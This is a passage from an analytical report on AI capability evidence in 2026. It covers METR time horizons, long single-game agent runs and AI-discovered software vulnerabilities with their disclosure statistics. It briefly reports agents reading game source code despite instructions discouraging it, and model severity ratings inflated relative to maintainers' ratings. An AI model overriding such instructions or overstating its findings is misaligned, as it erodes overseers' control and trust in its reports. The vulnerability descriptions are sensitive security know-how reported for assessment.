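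Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it back to hours, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart thus seems to rank models and track their progress well, even where its hours shouldn't be taken quite literally. The flat stretch mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, and for the strongest models all the curves nearly coincide. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than 30 hours might bring another flat or steep stretch. METR's November suite extends into that range, so a further doubling there may be easier or harder than earlier ones.

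Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much poorer guide to whether models can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which human time had little relation to whether models could answer questions about videos. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work, so a week-long horizon in programming doesn't imply a week-long horizon in accounting.

### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar workers

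METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Office and laboratory work is seldom like that. Requests may be vague, mistakes may be irreversible, and success may depend on other people. In a 2025 paper, METR rated tasks on 16 such factors, which it called messiness, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks but were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy ones. If that still holds, tidy tasks exaggerate what agents can do now but not how quickly they are improving. The weak results on judgment in November 2026 are a reason to doubt that it holds for every kind of work.

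The people METR times are also new to each task, unlike an employee who has worked on a program for years. METR therefore says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer. If somebody familiar with the code would need a third of the time, a horizon of 12 hours corresponds to four hours of that person's work. A horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model could do work that a company would give an outside contractor, but a poor guide to whether it could take over an experienced engineer's work.

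In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the combined effect of these differences, using data OpenAI and Google have published on how well models do at tasks inside each company. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours and the ratio for OpenAI at 133, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

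The larger ratio is probably too high, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR didn't measure it directly. METR's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in the spring, and with a doubling every 3.6 months it would have reached about six hours by September, 30 times the 12 minutes. Some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible as stated, an objection that Naam discusses, and these would lower a model's success rate whatever its ability. But it would take a great many impossible tasks to explain a factor of 30. Part of the gap may come from how success is judged, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times shorter when METR used maintainers' decisions instead of hidden tests.

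## Reports of single games played to the end

Many of the best-known results about AI models and games come from reports of a single game played to the end. These reports can show what an agent overlooked and how it recovered, details that average results in Civilization mostly leave out. Only one of the prominent cases from 2026 is strictly a strategy game. The others are a dungeon game, a survival game and a puzzle game, but they also require an agent to pursue one goal through thousands of actions.

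### Civilization VI and the second threat

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by Liam Wilkinson, one of the Civilization VI benchmark's two lead authors, describes a game that Claude Opus 4.6 lost. By the middle of the game, the agent had the strongest trade network on the map, allies on every border and a good chance of a diplomatic victory. But French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns, and a civilisation can win a cultural victory by attracting enough tourists from its rivals. When the agent recognised the danger, no peaceful countermeasure worked. It spent about 50 turns preparing nuclear strikes and destroyed the French city of Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, by a different type of victory from the one the agent was trying to block.

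The agent could miss the cultural threat for so long because it saw only the information it requested, as in the benchmark's other games. Wilkinson calls this the sensorium effect. The agent's overview of the game is only four lines of text, and an enemy soldier two tiles from a city appears only if the agent also requests a list of units. In another game, the agent played India and built up its science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

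The interface explains the second lapse less well. A single request returns the progress towards all six kinds of victory, and 50 turns is long enough for at least two of the checks that the playbook recommends. An agent in the middle of a long project probably neglects the wider game because it has many more immediate questions to ask, such as when its bombs will be ready. The benchmark's other results fit this explanation. Andrews and colleagues found that agents didn't monitor the wider game more closely as the end approached. Opus 4.6 was also the agent in three of the eight defeats where there was no late check on rivals' progress.

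One dramatic game from a project that lasted months can't show how often this happens. The harness may also be partly at fault, since Wilkinson writes that the tools the agent needed for its response failed. Wilkinson built the 76 tools with the help of Claude Code, which also tested them by playing. Andrews and colleagues suggest that a harness could make the regular checks itself or raise an alarm, but they haven't tested this.

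### NetHack

To win NetHack, a player must explore dozens of randomly generated dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and offer it to a god, which players call ascending. Death normally ends the game for good, so one careless move can waste weeks of play, and most people who try NetHack never ascend.

GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on 21 September 2026 after 37,140 game turns, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026). Kenny found no earlier win by a language model. The model played on Hardfought, a public server that publishes a record of each finished game, so the win itself is easy to verify.

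Kenny had spent part of the previous winter building a NetHack harness by hand, convinced that a model would need a carefully designed one to win. Astra ended up writing its own, and Kenny neither contributed code nor read Astra's. The harness gave the model the terminal screen with some added structure and let it send actions in batches, with safeguards against blindly repeating a key. Ordinary code handled the tedious parts, and the agent kept its notes in files instead of relying on one long conversation.

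Astra could also consult NetHack's source code, which contains the exact rules for every monster and item. Human players have long used guides based on the same code, and the code doesn't reveal the layout of a particular dungeon. But the win doesn't show whether Astra could have worked out the rules by playing. Its character, a dwarven Valkyrie, is also one of the easiest to win with.

Kenny chose NetHack partly because a model can correctly explain how to deal with a monster and then fail to do it. Earlier models knew the rules but did not win. Astra nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third.

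### Minecraft

Minecraft is much more forgiving. A player who dies drops everything but comes back to life at a bed, and anyone who reaches the spot within about five minutes can pick up the items. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers placed four agents in a random world on Easy difficulty and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, with each agent dying about every 11 minutes on average.

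An agent acted by writing short programs, for example to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft players, ran each program and returned text describing the result or the error. About 22% of the programs ended in an error.

The steps depended on one another. To reach the dragon, the team had to find an underground portal and fill it with twelve Eyes of Ender, which require materials from another dimension. Bringing back one of these materials took more than six hours, partly because an agent burned to death while carrying it. An Eye of Ender flies towards the portal when thrown, so one agent threw two from different places and calculated where their paths crossed. Its estimate was only 43 metres off. Another agent then drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Two agents told a teammate exactly where the eyes were and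 when they would vanish, and the teammate recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

The dragon took up about half of the run. Ten crystals kept restoring its health, as practically every guide to the game explains, and Faldor and colleagues say the model knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training. But as in NetHack, the model had trouble using its knowledge at the right moment. Nearly eight hours passed after the portal opened before an agent pointed out the crystals and worked out how to reach them. The agents needed almost five more hours to destroy them all, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

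The researchers supplied the goal, the library and general instructions to write reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly. They gave no strategy and assigned no roles, and nobody stepped in during the run. But Mineflayer gave the agents information that human players don't get, such as the position of ore behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and a plugin planned their walking routes. The tokens cost about $520 at an introductory price, or twice that at the standard price.

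Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon. One played on a known map with the difficulty set to Peaceful. The other used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on the harder Normal difficulty but gave it 37 ready-made tools for Minecraft. The DeepMind team's claim to be first therefore depends on how little game-specific help people provided.

GPT-6 Astra had failed to finish the game in a 141-hour test by Vals AI, though it got further than any other model tested. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that an exploding monster destroyed Astra's bed and the chest holding its best items, and that Astra then spent several hours growing potatoes. The harnesses differed, so the two runs don't show which model is better. A team of four has an advantage in such a situation, because one explosion is unlikely to destroy everyone's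 equipment.

### Portal and Pokémon

Portal is a puzzle game about getting through a series of rooms by opening linked doorways in their surfaces. Pokémon is a role-playing game about collecting creatures and making them fight. Both test the same persistence as strategy games, because an agent has to remember what it has tried and avoid going in circles for hours. But they are not strategy games, and they have no rival who gets closer to winning while the player is busy elsewhere.

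In September 2026, an enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play Portal from start to finish. The run took 3,336 tool calls and about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The harness paused the game while the model was thinking and gave it screenshots and the character's position. The game resumed after the model sent a sequence of inputs, which removed most of the need for quick reactions. Notebookcheck reports that Astra had no walkthrough, but many are online, so the model may have seen solutions in training. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

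The Pokémon runs of 2025 depended much more on their harnesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro first finished Pokémon Blue after about 816 hours, and a newer version of the model with an improved harness needed 406. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a simpler harness, earned only three of the eight badges a player needs to finish the game. According to The Decoder, Gemini's harness supplied data from the game's memory, a text map of explored areas, and two helper agents, one for planning routes and one for boulder puzzles. The gap between Gemini and Claude is therefore poor evidence of how the models themselves compare.

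By June 2026, a model could manage without most of this help. Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the original games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Anthropic's description of the set-up as a "minimal, vision-only harness".

| Game | Model | Length | Token cost at list prices | Attempts | What people supplied |
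|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization VI | Claude Opus 4.6 | over 300 turns | $31–$229 per game with this harness | one of many games | 76 tools and a playbook |
| NetHack | GPT-6 Astra | 37,140 turns | – | 3 | the goal and access to the source code |
| Minecraft | four Gemini 4 Argon agents | 27 h 14 min | about $520 | 1 | the goal, general instructions and a control library |
| Portal | GPT-6 Astra | about 24 h | $571 | 1 reported | the goal and tools for control and pausing |

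### When the model writes a program that plays

The Minecraft agents moved the players through programs rather than by pressing keys. Half of these programs ran for 34 seconds or less before a model read the result and decided what to do next, so it is fair to say that the models were playing.

In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), a coding agent receives a description of a game, a basic interface and an empty file. It experiments with no fixed time limit and writes a program that can play the game. The finished program then plays games that the agent has never seen, with no model involved.

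The games include StarCraft II and Freeciv, an open-source game similar to Civilization. Each program played 16 games in its final test, and GPT-6 Astra developed its programs in three separate sessions for each setting.

| Game and setting | Claude Fable 5, average win rate | GPT-6 Astra, wins out of 16 in each session |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, strongest built-in AI that doesn't cheat | 59% | 12, 16, 16 |
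| StarCraft II, strongest built-in AI that cheats | 0% | 16, 5, 12 |
| Freeciv, normal difficulty, one opponent | 4.7% | 16, 16, 16 |

These results are far better than language models achieved in StarCraft II when they gave the orders themselves. A program, unlike a language model, doesn't need several seconds for each decision. But the opponents were only the game's built-in AI, whereas AlphaStar earned its grandmaster rank against people.

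Writing such a program is itself a long task in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In one StarCraft session, the agent noticed that a win had used almost all the time allowed. It found that its army was wandering because the program had no record of where enemy buildings were. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the same scenario then took 67% less game time.

The program plays the final games, though, and can respond only in ways that the agent built into it. In Civilization VI, Claude failed to notice something unexpected during a game, and games played by a finished program can't test whether a model would do better. Astra deserves credit for building Freeciv programs that won all 48 games under the conditions they were written for, but they won only 74% of the games with a clear result under seven other conditions. They did worst when a second opponent joined.

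Huang and Xiao also offer a little evidence on whether reading a game's source code helps. In a small dungeon game they wrote for the study, agents read the source in 30 of 292 trials, although the instructions discouraged it. The programs from those trials did no better than the others in the final test. NetHack has far more rules to look up, so its source may well have been more useful to Astra.

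### What one success proves

Random key presses would practically never win NetHack, so a single ascension proves that Astra can do it with that harness. It says very little about how often. One win in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, using a 95% interval. The lower limit is the rate at which an agent would have only a 2.5% chance of winning at least once in three attempts. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of winning no more than once:

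1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.008

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.906

This calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed in advance. If Kenny had planned to stop at the first win, the upper limit would be about 84%, because a very reliable agent would probably have won sooner. The calculation also assumes the same chance of winning each time, but the attempts were not identical, so there may be no single rate to estimate. The third attempt may have been more likely to succeed than the first.

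The Minecraft team succeeded in its only attempt, for which the same method gives a range from 2.5% to 100%. Faldor and colleagues state that this was their first launch, which rules out earlier unreported failures.

A report on a single session can give a misleading picture of a model, as the StarCraft and Freeciv programs show. Against the strongest cheating AI, the same model with the same instructions produced one program that won every game and another that won five of 16. In an easier Freeciv setting, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about 190 hours in one session and tried some 300 versions, but its final program won none of its 16 games. The programs from two other sessions in that setting won 12 and 16 games.

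Repeating a run is the only way to narrow the range. To show with 95% confidence that the Minecraft team wins at least 90% of the time, researchers would need 29 wins in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At $520 per run, that would cost about $15,000, compared with $10,500 for the models in the Civilization V tests.

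## Reports of vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for decades

A single discovered vulnerability, like a single win in a game, doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. It is still useful, because one discovery is enough for the software's maintainers to fix the flaw.

The best-known early discovery came from Big Sleep, an agent built by two Google research groups, Project Zero and DeepMind. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database that runs inside most phones and browsers. The error was recent, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Google's researchers had narrowed the search by giving the agent recent changes to the code and asking it to look for related mistakes. By March 2026, according to the think tank ICIT, Google was saying that Big Sleep and a companion tool could find and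 fix deep vulnerabilities autonomously.

In 2026, agents began to find much older flaws. In January, the OpenSSL project, whose library encrypts a large share of internet traffic, announced 12 vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE reports that its system found all 12, including some that were decades old. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. The best-documented case followed in April, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

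### The OpenBSD flaw

OpenBSD is a free operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was in its code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. TCP splits data into numbered packets, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. Originally the receiver could only report an unbroken series, so if packet 3 went missing, the sender also resent packets 4 to 10, even if they had arrived. An extension proposed in 1996 solved this problem, and the programmer Niels Provos added it to OpenBSD in November 1998.

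The new code kept a list of the gaps in the data that had arrived. Carlini and colleagues describe two mistakes in it. The code did not fully check some incoming values, which was normally harmless. It also failed to handle a case that looked impossible because it required one number to meet two contradictory conditions. The case could arise because the code compared numbers in a way that was reliable only for ordinary traffic. By combining the two mistakes, an attacker could crash OpenBSD machines over the network as often as they liked.

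A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the missing check was harmless and that the unhandled situation would never occur. Seeing the vulnerability required connecting the two and also doubting the arithmetic. Random testing would probably not have helped much, because so few inputs produce all of these conditions at once.

In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) recalls reviewing the vulnerable code, adding it to OpenBSD and forgetting about it. The vulnerability then survived for 27 years. Provos considers this more useful evidence of what careful human review will miss than thirty years spent finding vulnerabilities in other people's software.

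### What people did and what the model did

Anthropic says in its public announcement that the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". This describes the runs themselves, but people did a good deal of work before and after them.

A small team at Anthropic chose the projects to search and concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify and partly because its members knew them well. The team reused a simple harness from its work with earlier models. In this harness, Claude Code runs on an isolated computer with a copy of the software and its source code, and gets a short, general instruction to look for a vulnerability.

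The harness also has Claude rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then examine different files, starting with the highest-rated, so that hundreds of agents don't all report the same flaw. People chose OpenBSD, but Claude's ratings largely determined which of its files the agents examined first.

Nobody intervened after the initial instruction. In a typical run, the agent reads the code, suspects a vulnerability and runs the software to test for it, adding debugging code if necessary. It then either reports a flaw with a demonstration or states that it found nothing. Another agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and important enough to pursue. Anthropic's staff sort the remaining reports and send the most serious to professional security reviewers, who check them by hand before the maintainers hear about them.

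These reviewers had checked 198 reports by the time of the announcement. They gave 89% of the flaws the same severity as Claude had, and 98% were within one level. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, calls this "impressive, but incomplete", because Anthropic had not published how often the model flags sound code as vulnerable. Schneier and Lie describe the published cases as a highlight reel.

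Their objection is fair for the thousands of other flaws that Anthropic said it had found but could not yet describe. The 198 reports had already passed the model's own filter, so agreement about their severity reveals little about how many false alarms there were before filtering. The objection is weaker against the individual cases. A sanitizer shows whether a memory error is real, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms in FFmpeg, where they relied on one.

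For some of the undisclosed flaws, Anthropic published a hash of its report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

### What the search cost

Anthropic ran its harness on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

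Fifty dollars would have paid for two or three average runs. If those had been drawn at random from Anthropic's thousand, the chance of including the successful one would have been about 1 in 400. The realistic cost of finding the flaw is therefore the cost of the whole search, minus the value of the other findings. If there were between 36 and 72 of those ("several dozen"), the average cost per finding was between about $280 and $560, though most of the findings were less serious than this flaw.

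It is also uncertain whether a second search at the same price would find the flaw again. Suppose each run has one chance in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 runs all miss the flaw is then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If one run in 1,000 finds the vulnerability, a 95% chance of finding it would require about 3,000 runs, costing up to $60,000. But that rate is a guess from a single success. By the method used for the NetHack win, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. The runs also weren't really alike, since they examined different files. An agent that starts with the right file may succeed quite often, in which case most of the money is spent on examining the other files.

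The $20,000 does not include the wages of the people who built the harness and checked the reports, but it is still a small sum for a search of an operating system's code. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost less, roughly $10,000.

### Video, firmware and particle accelerators

Nearly every major video service uses FFmpeg. Researchers have fuzzed it heavily, and there are academic papers on how to fuzz video libraries like it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in its code for H.264, one of the most common video formats. The code marked empty entries in a table with a number that could also be a real entry, though ordinary video never comes close to causing this overlap. The flaw lets an attacker write a small amount of data in the wrong place. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

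The server-firmware flaw is more serious. Most hardware makers build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts, from the open-source project EDK II. Its code for loading an operating system over a network calculated a length incorrectly, which could let an attacker take control before the operating system starts. The project rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

Google and Anthropic found the 18-year-old UEFI flaw separately, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Google's firmware security team found it first, in May 2026, using a system based on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. The team then built a demonstration attack. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old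 vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how an unreleased research model found the flaw in early September. The model worked from the code alone, without crash records or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked its work before the fix went to the maintainers.

EDK II's maintainers published the flaw only on 22 October, so no public description of it was available to either company's model. Two different models, in different harnesses, found it within four months, which makes a lucky accident unlikely. It also suggests that an attacker with a good model could have found the flaw.

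Of the four cases, the oldest flaws are in EPICS, which research facilities use to control equipment such as particle accelerators. *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed four EPICS flaws in October 2026, one of them critical. They were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. Cipher, an autonomous system from the company Causal Security, started with no knowledge of EPICS and found all four in three hours and 49 minutes. These details come from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The search time understates the total effort because it excludes the work of building Cipher, but it suggests that repeating such a search on other software would be quick.

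In April, Schneier and Lie predicted that models like Mythos Preview would do worst on software unlike their training data, such as industrial control systems and older embedded systems. Six months later, Cipher succeeded on EPICS, which is control software, in an afternoon. This only partly tests the prediction, because EPICS is open source and much of it is written in C and C++, like the programs on which agents had already done well. The result is little evidence of how agents would do on closed systems in unusual languages.

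### What a flaw's age shows

Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on unknown flaws, or zero-days, largely because there is no published report that a model could have remembered from its training. The model may well have learned from reports of similar flaws, but so do human experts. The age of a flaw doesn't affect this argument, because an unreported flaw introduced last week is just as absent from the training data as one from 1998.

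A flaw's age, such as 27 years, seems to be evidence that it was hard to find, but only if experts were looking. The four cases differ a lot in how much experts had looked.

| Software | Reported age | Earlier scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Unusually close review by the project's own developers |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | Heavy fuzzing and human review |
| EDK II | 18 years | Four revisions, audits and fuzzing, but no designated maintainer for this part since mid-2023 |
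| EPICS | 14.5 to 31.5 years | Probably little |

Old programs should contain some very old flaws even if all their flaws are fairly easy to find, and the oldest are naturally the ones that make the news. Suppose that a program starts with 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and that people have a 10% chance of finding each remaining one in any year. After 27 years, 0.9²⁷ of the flaws, or about six, will be left. If people hardly look and the yearly chance is only 2%, more than half will still be there after 31 years.

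For EPICS, the most likely explanation is that few people had looked. Krell says that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of flaws, so attackers and defenders both focused on famous products. Roland Lindsey of Finite State, another security firm, tells companies that haven't seen such flaws in their systems, "you haven't looked". Both firms sell security services and gain from such warnings, but the explanation is plausible.

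EDK II is a mixed case, because people had examined the faulty code at least occasionally, but nobody was responsible for the package when the two models searched it. That February, EDK II's maintainers had put it at the top of their list of packages in need of a maintainer. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, and that auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it. In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the package's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, but missed the miscalculation, which had been in that code since 2010.

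The age of a flaw depends on where one starts counting. The Hacker News first gave the age of the EDK II flaw as 16 years, counting from its arrival in the IPv6 code, and later as 18, counting from the original miscalculation in April 2008. In FFmpeg, the underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it only became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it. Counted from the original mistake, the FFmpeg flaw would be about 23 years old.

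The OpenBSD flaw is impressive mainly because good reviewers had every incentive to find it and because its parts look harmless until somebody combines them. A critic of Anthropic's claims has also provided some direct evidence of how hard the flaw is to recognise.

### Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit

Two days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fort, who works at AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models, which got a single request and no tools.

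All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120B explained it completely and suggested essentially the right repair. Kimi K2 came close, and the other six did less well. One of those six, Qwen3 32B, described the code as robust.

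In these tests, the models received the faulty function directly, often with hints about what to consider, and Fort admits that they didn't search whole projects. In a Hacker News discussion (evelinag, 2026), a user called tao_oat agreed with Fort that finding complex flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview but called the results somewhat misleading because of the hints. Another user replied that a good harness would produce such hints by itself. That may be true, but AISLE's experiment didn't test it.

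After a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE showed six models both the faulty and repaired versions, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. The original result of eight out of eight is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that called all code vulnerable would have done just as well on the faulty version.

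False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. In a project with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that recognises all ten but also flags 1% of the sound ones will produce about 100 false alarms. At the rate in AISLE's test, it would produce more than 6,600, though the real figure should be lower because the repaired code in that test probably looks more suspicious than average. Critics therefore reply that finding the right code is the hard part. Fort accepts that the false alarms would overwhelm maintainers and regards them as further proof that the surrounding system is essential.

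Anthropic's harness also narrowed the task by pointing each agent at one file, so the contrast with its search is slightly smaller than it looks. But nobody told the agents which file was faulty, or whether any was.

A better way to separate the effects of the model and the harness is to change only one of them. Carlini and colleagues compared models this way on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz archive. They gave each model one run per entry point and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. The choice of model clearly affected the results, especially the severity of the crashes. However,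 the older models still caused many crashes, and the comparison included no small or open models.

Epoch AI also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and Mythos Preview's lead was larger in exploiting them. When Anthropic gave models a set of flaws from Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Fort likewise suspects that the most inventive parts of Anthropic's attacks were beyond the small models.

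Some of the best support for Fort's view on discovery comes from Provos, who found the OpenBSD flaw again with three other models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, which anyone can download. He used his own open-source harness, in which a conventional program moves specialised agents through fixed stages and doesn't let a model end an investigation by declaring that the code looks fine. If an investigation stalls, the program calls in a person. Provos concludes that finding vulnerabilities "is an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". But the flaw was already public and was in code he had written himself, so he knew there was something to find. GLM 5.1 is also too large to run on a laptop, so its result is weak evidence for what small models can do.

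Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models, while AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort considers decisive and uses its report on OpenSSL to invite companies to have it examine their code. AISLE's confirmed discoveries are therefore better evidence for its position than its tests on isolated functions. By April 2026, it counted over 180 flaws in more than 30 projects that outsiders had validated. In September, AISLE announced six vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none there. Curl's maintainers repaired all six. A search with a frontier model can evidently miss real flaws that another system finds. But AISLE uses a range of models in its searches, including Anthropic's, so its discoveries don't show that small models are enough.

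## What happened to the vulnerabilities after they were reported

Many of the flaws that AI systems reported in 2026 are still unfixed, unlike the six that AISLE found in curl. A discovery protects users only after someone has confirmed the flaw, told the maintainers, fixed the code and persuaded people to install the fix. A headline total means little unless readers know which of these steps it counts.

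Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models so that they could search important software for flaws. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the project's total at 129,000 flaws. A month later, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217 fixes. Both numbers can be right because they count different things. The 217 are the flaws that a public record of the open-source work marks as fixed. Most of the 129,000 must be in the partners' own software, because Anthropic's list for open-source software had fewer than 38,000 entries.

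### From candidate to installed fix

For the open-source part, a dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives a separate count for almost every stage.

| Stage | What it means | Count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | An outside security firm examined it | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | The firm judged it to be real | 6,009 |
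| Reported | The maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Fixed | The maintainers released a repair after the report | 629 |
| Installed | Users run the repaired version | unknown |

Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, or less than 2% of the candidates.

A finding doesn't have to pass through every stage in the table. Six outside firms reproduce findings, rate them and write reports for the maintainers, but only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not gone out through the firms. Some duplicate known flaws, but Anthropic says that many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

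There is also no count of the reports that maintainers accepted. "Acknowledged" means only that they replied, possibly to reject the report.

### What the reviewers confirmed

The firms reviewed 17% of the candidates and found that 94.2% of those were real. Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that look most serious, so the rate among the other 83% could be very different. The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code.

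Severity is harder to judge than whether a bug exists. In Anthropic's April sample of 198 reports, human reviewers mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings, and 98% of the ratings were within one level of the reviewers' own. That 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and a model that rated every flaw "high" would be within one level on all but the low-severity ones.

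Later and larger samples show less agreement. According to an Anthropic update quoted by longform.social, by May the firms had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62%, as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated. Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

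Part of this gap arises because a maintainer can often tell that an attacker has no way to reach a faulty function, while ratings from a model or an outside firm mainly reflect what would happen if one did. Maintainers' ratings exist only for some findings, usually those with a published advisory, so the 51.3% may not hold for the rest. Still, ratings that are nearly all "high" or "critical" do little to help a maintainer with fifty reports decide which to open first.

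### What maintainers received

For years, maintainers complained about AI "slop", meaning well-written reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says maintainers have since gone from receiving mostly slop to receiving high-quality reports. The curl project's experience only partly supports this.

In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings from Mythos Preview that had been reported as confirmed vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real but low-severity vulnerability, which took hours of checking to establish, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

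In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up. Anthropic could check far more projects this way because it no longer needed an outside firm to review every finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the outcome for 34 published reports to curl. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity ones, and had yet to assess nine. About a quarter of the 25 they had judged were therefore vulnerabilities, which is well below 94% and is the rate that matters to volunteers reading the reports. The two rates measure different things, since an outside firm had checked the findings behind the 94%, and a firm may count a bug as real that curl doesn't regard as a security problem.

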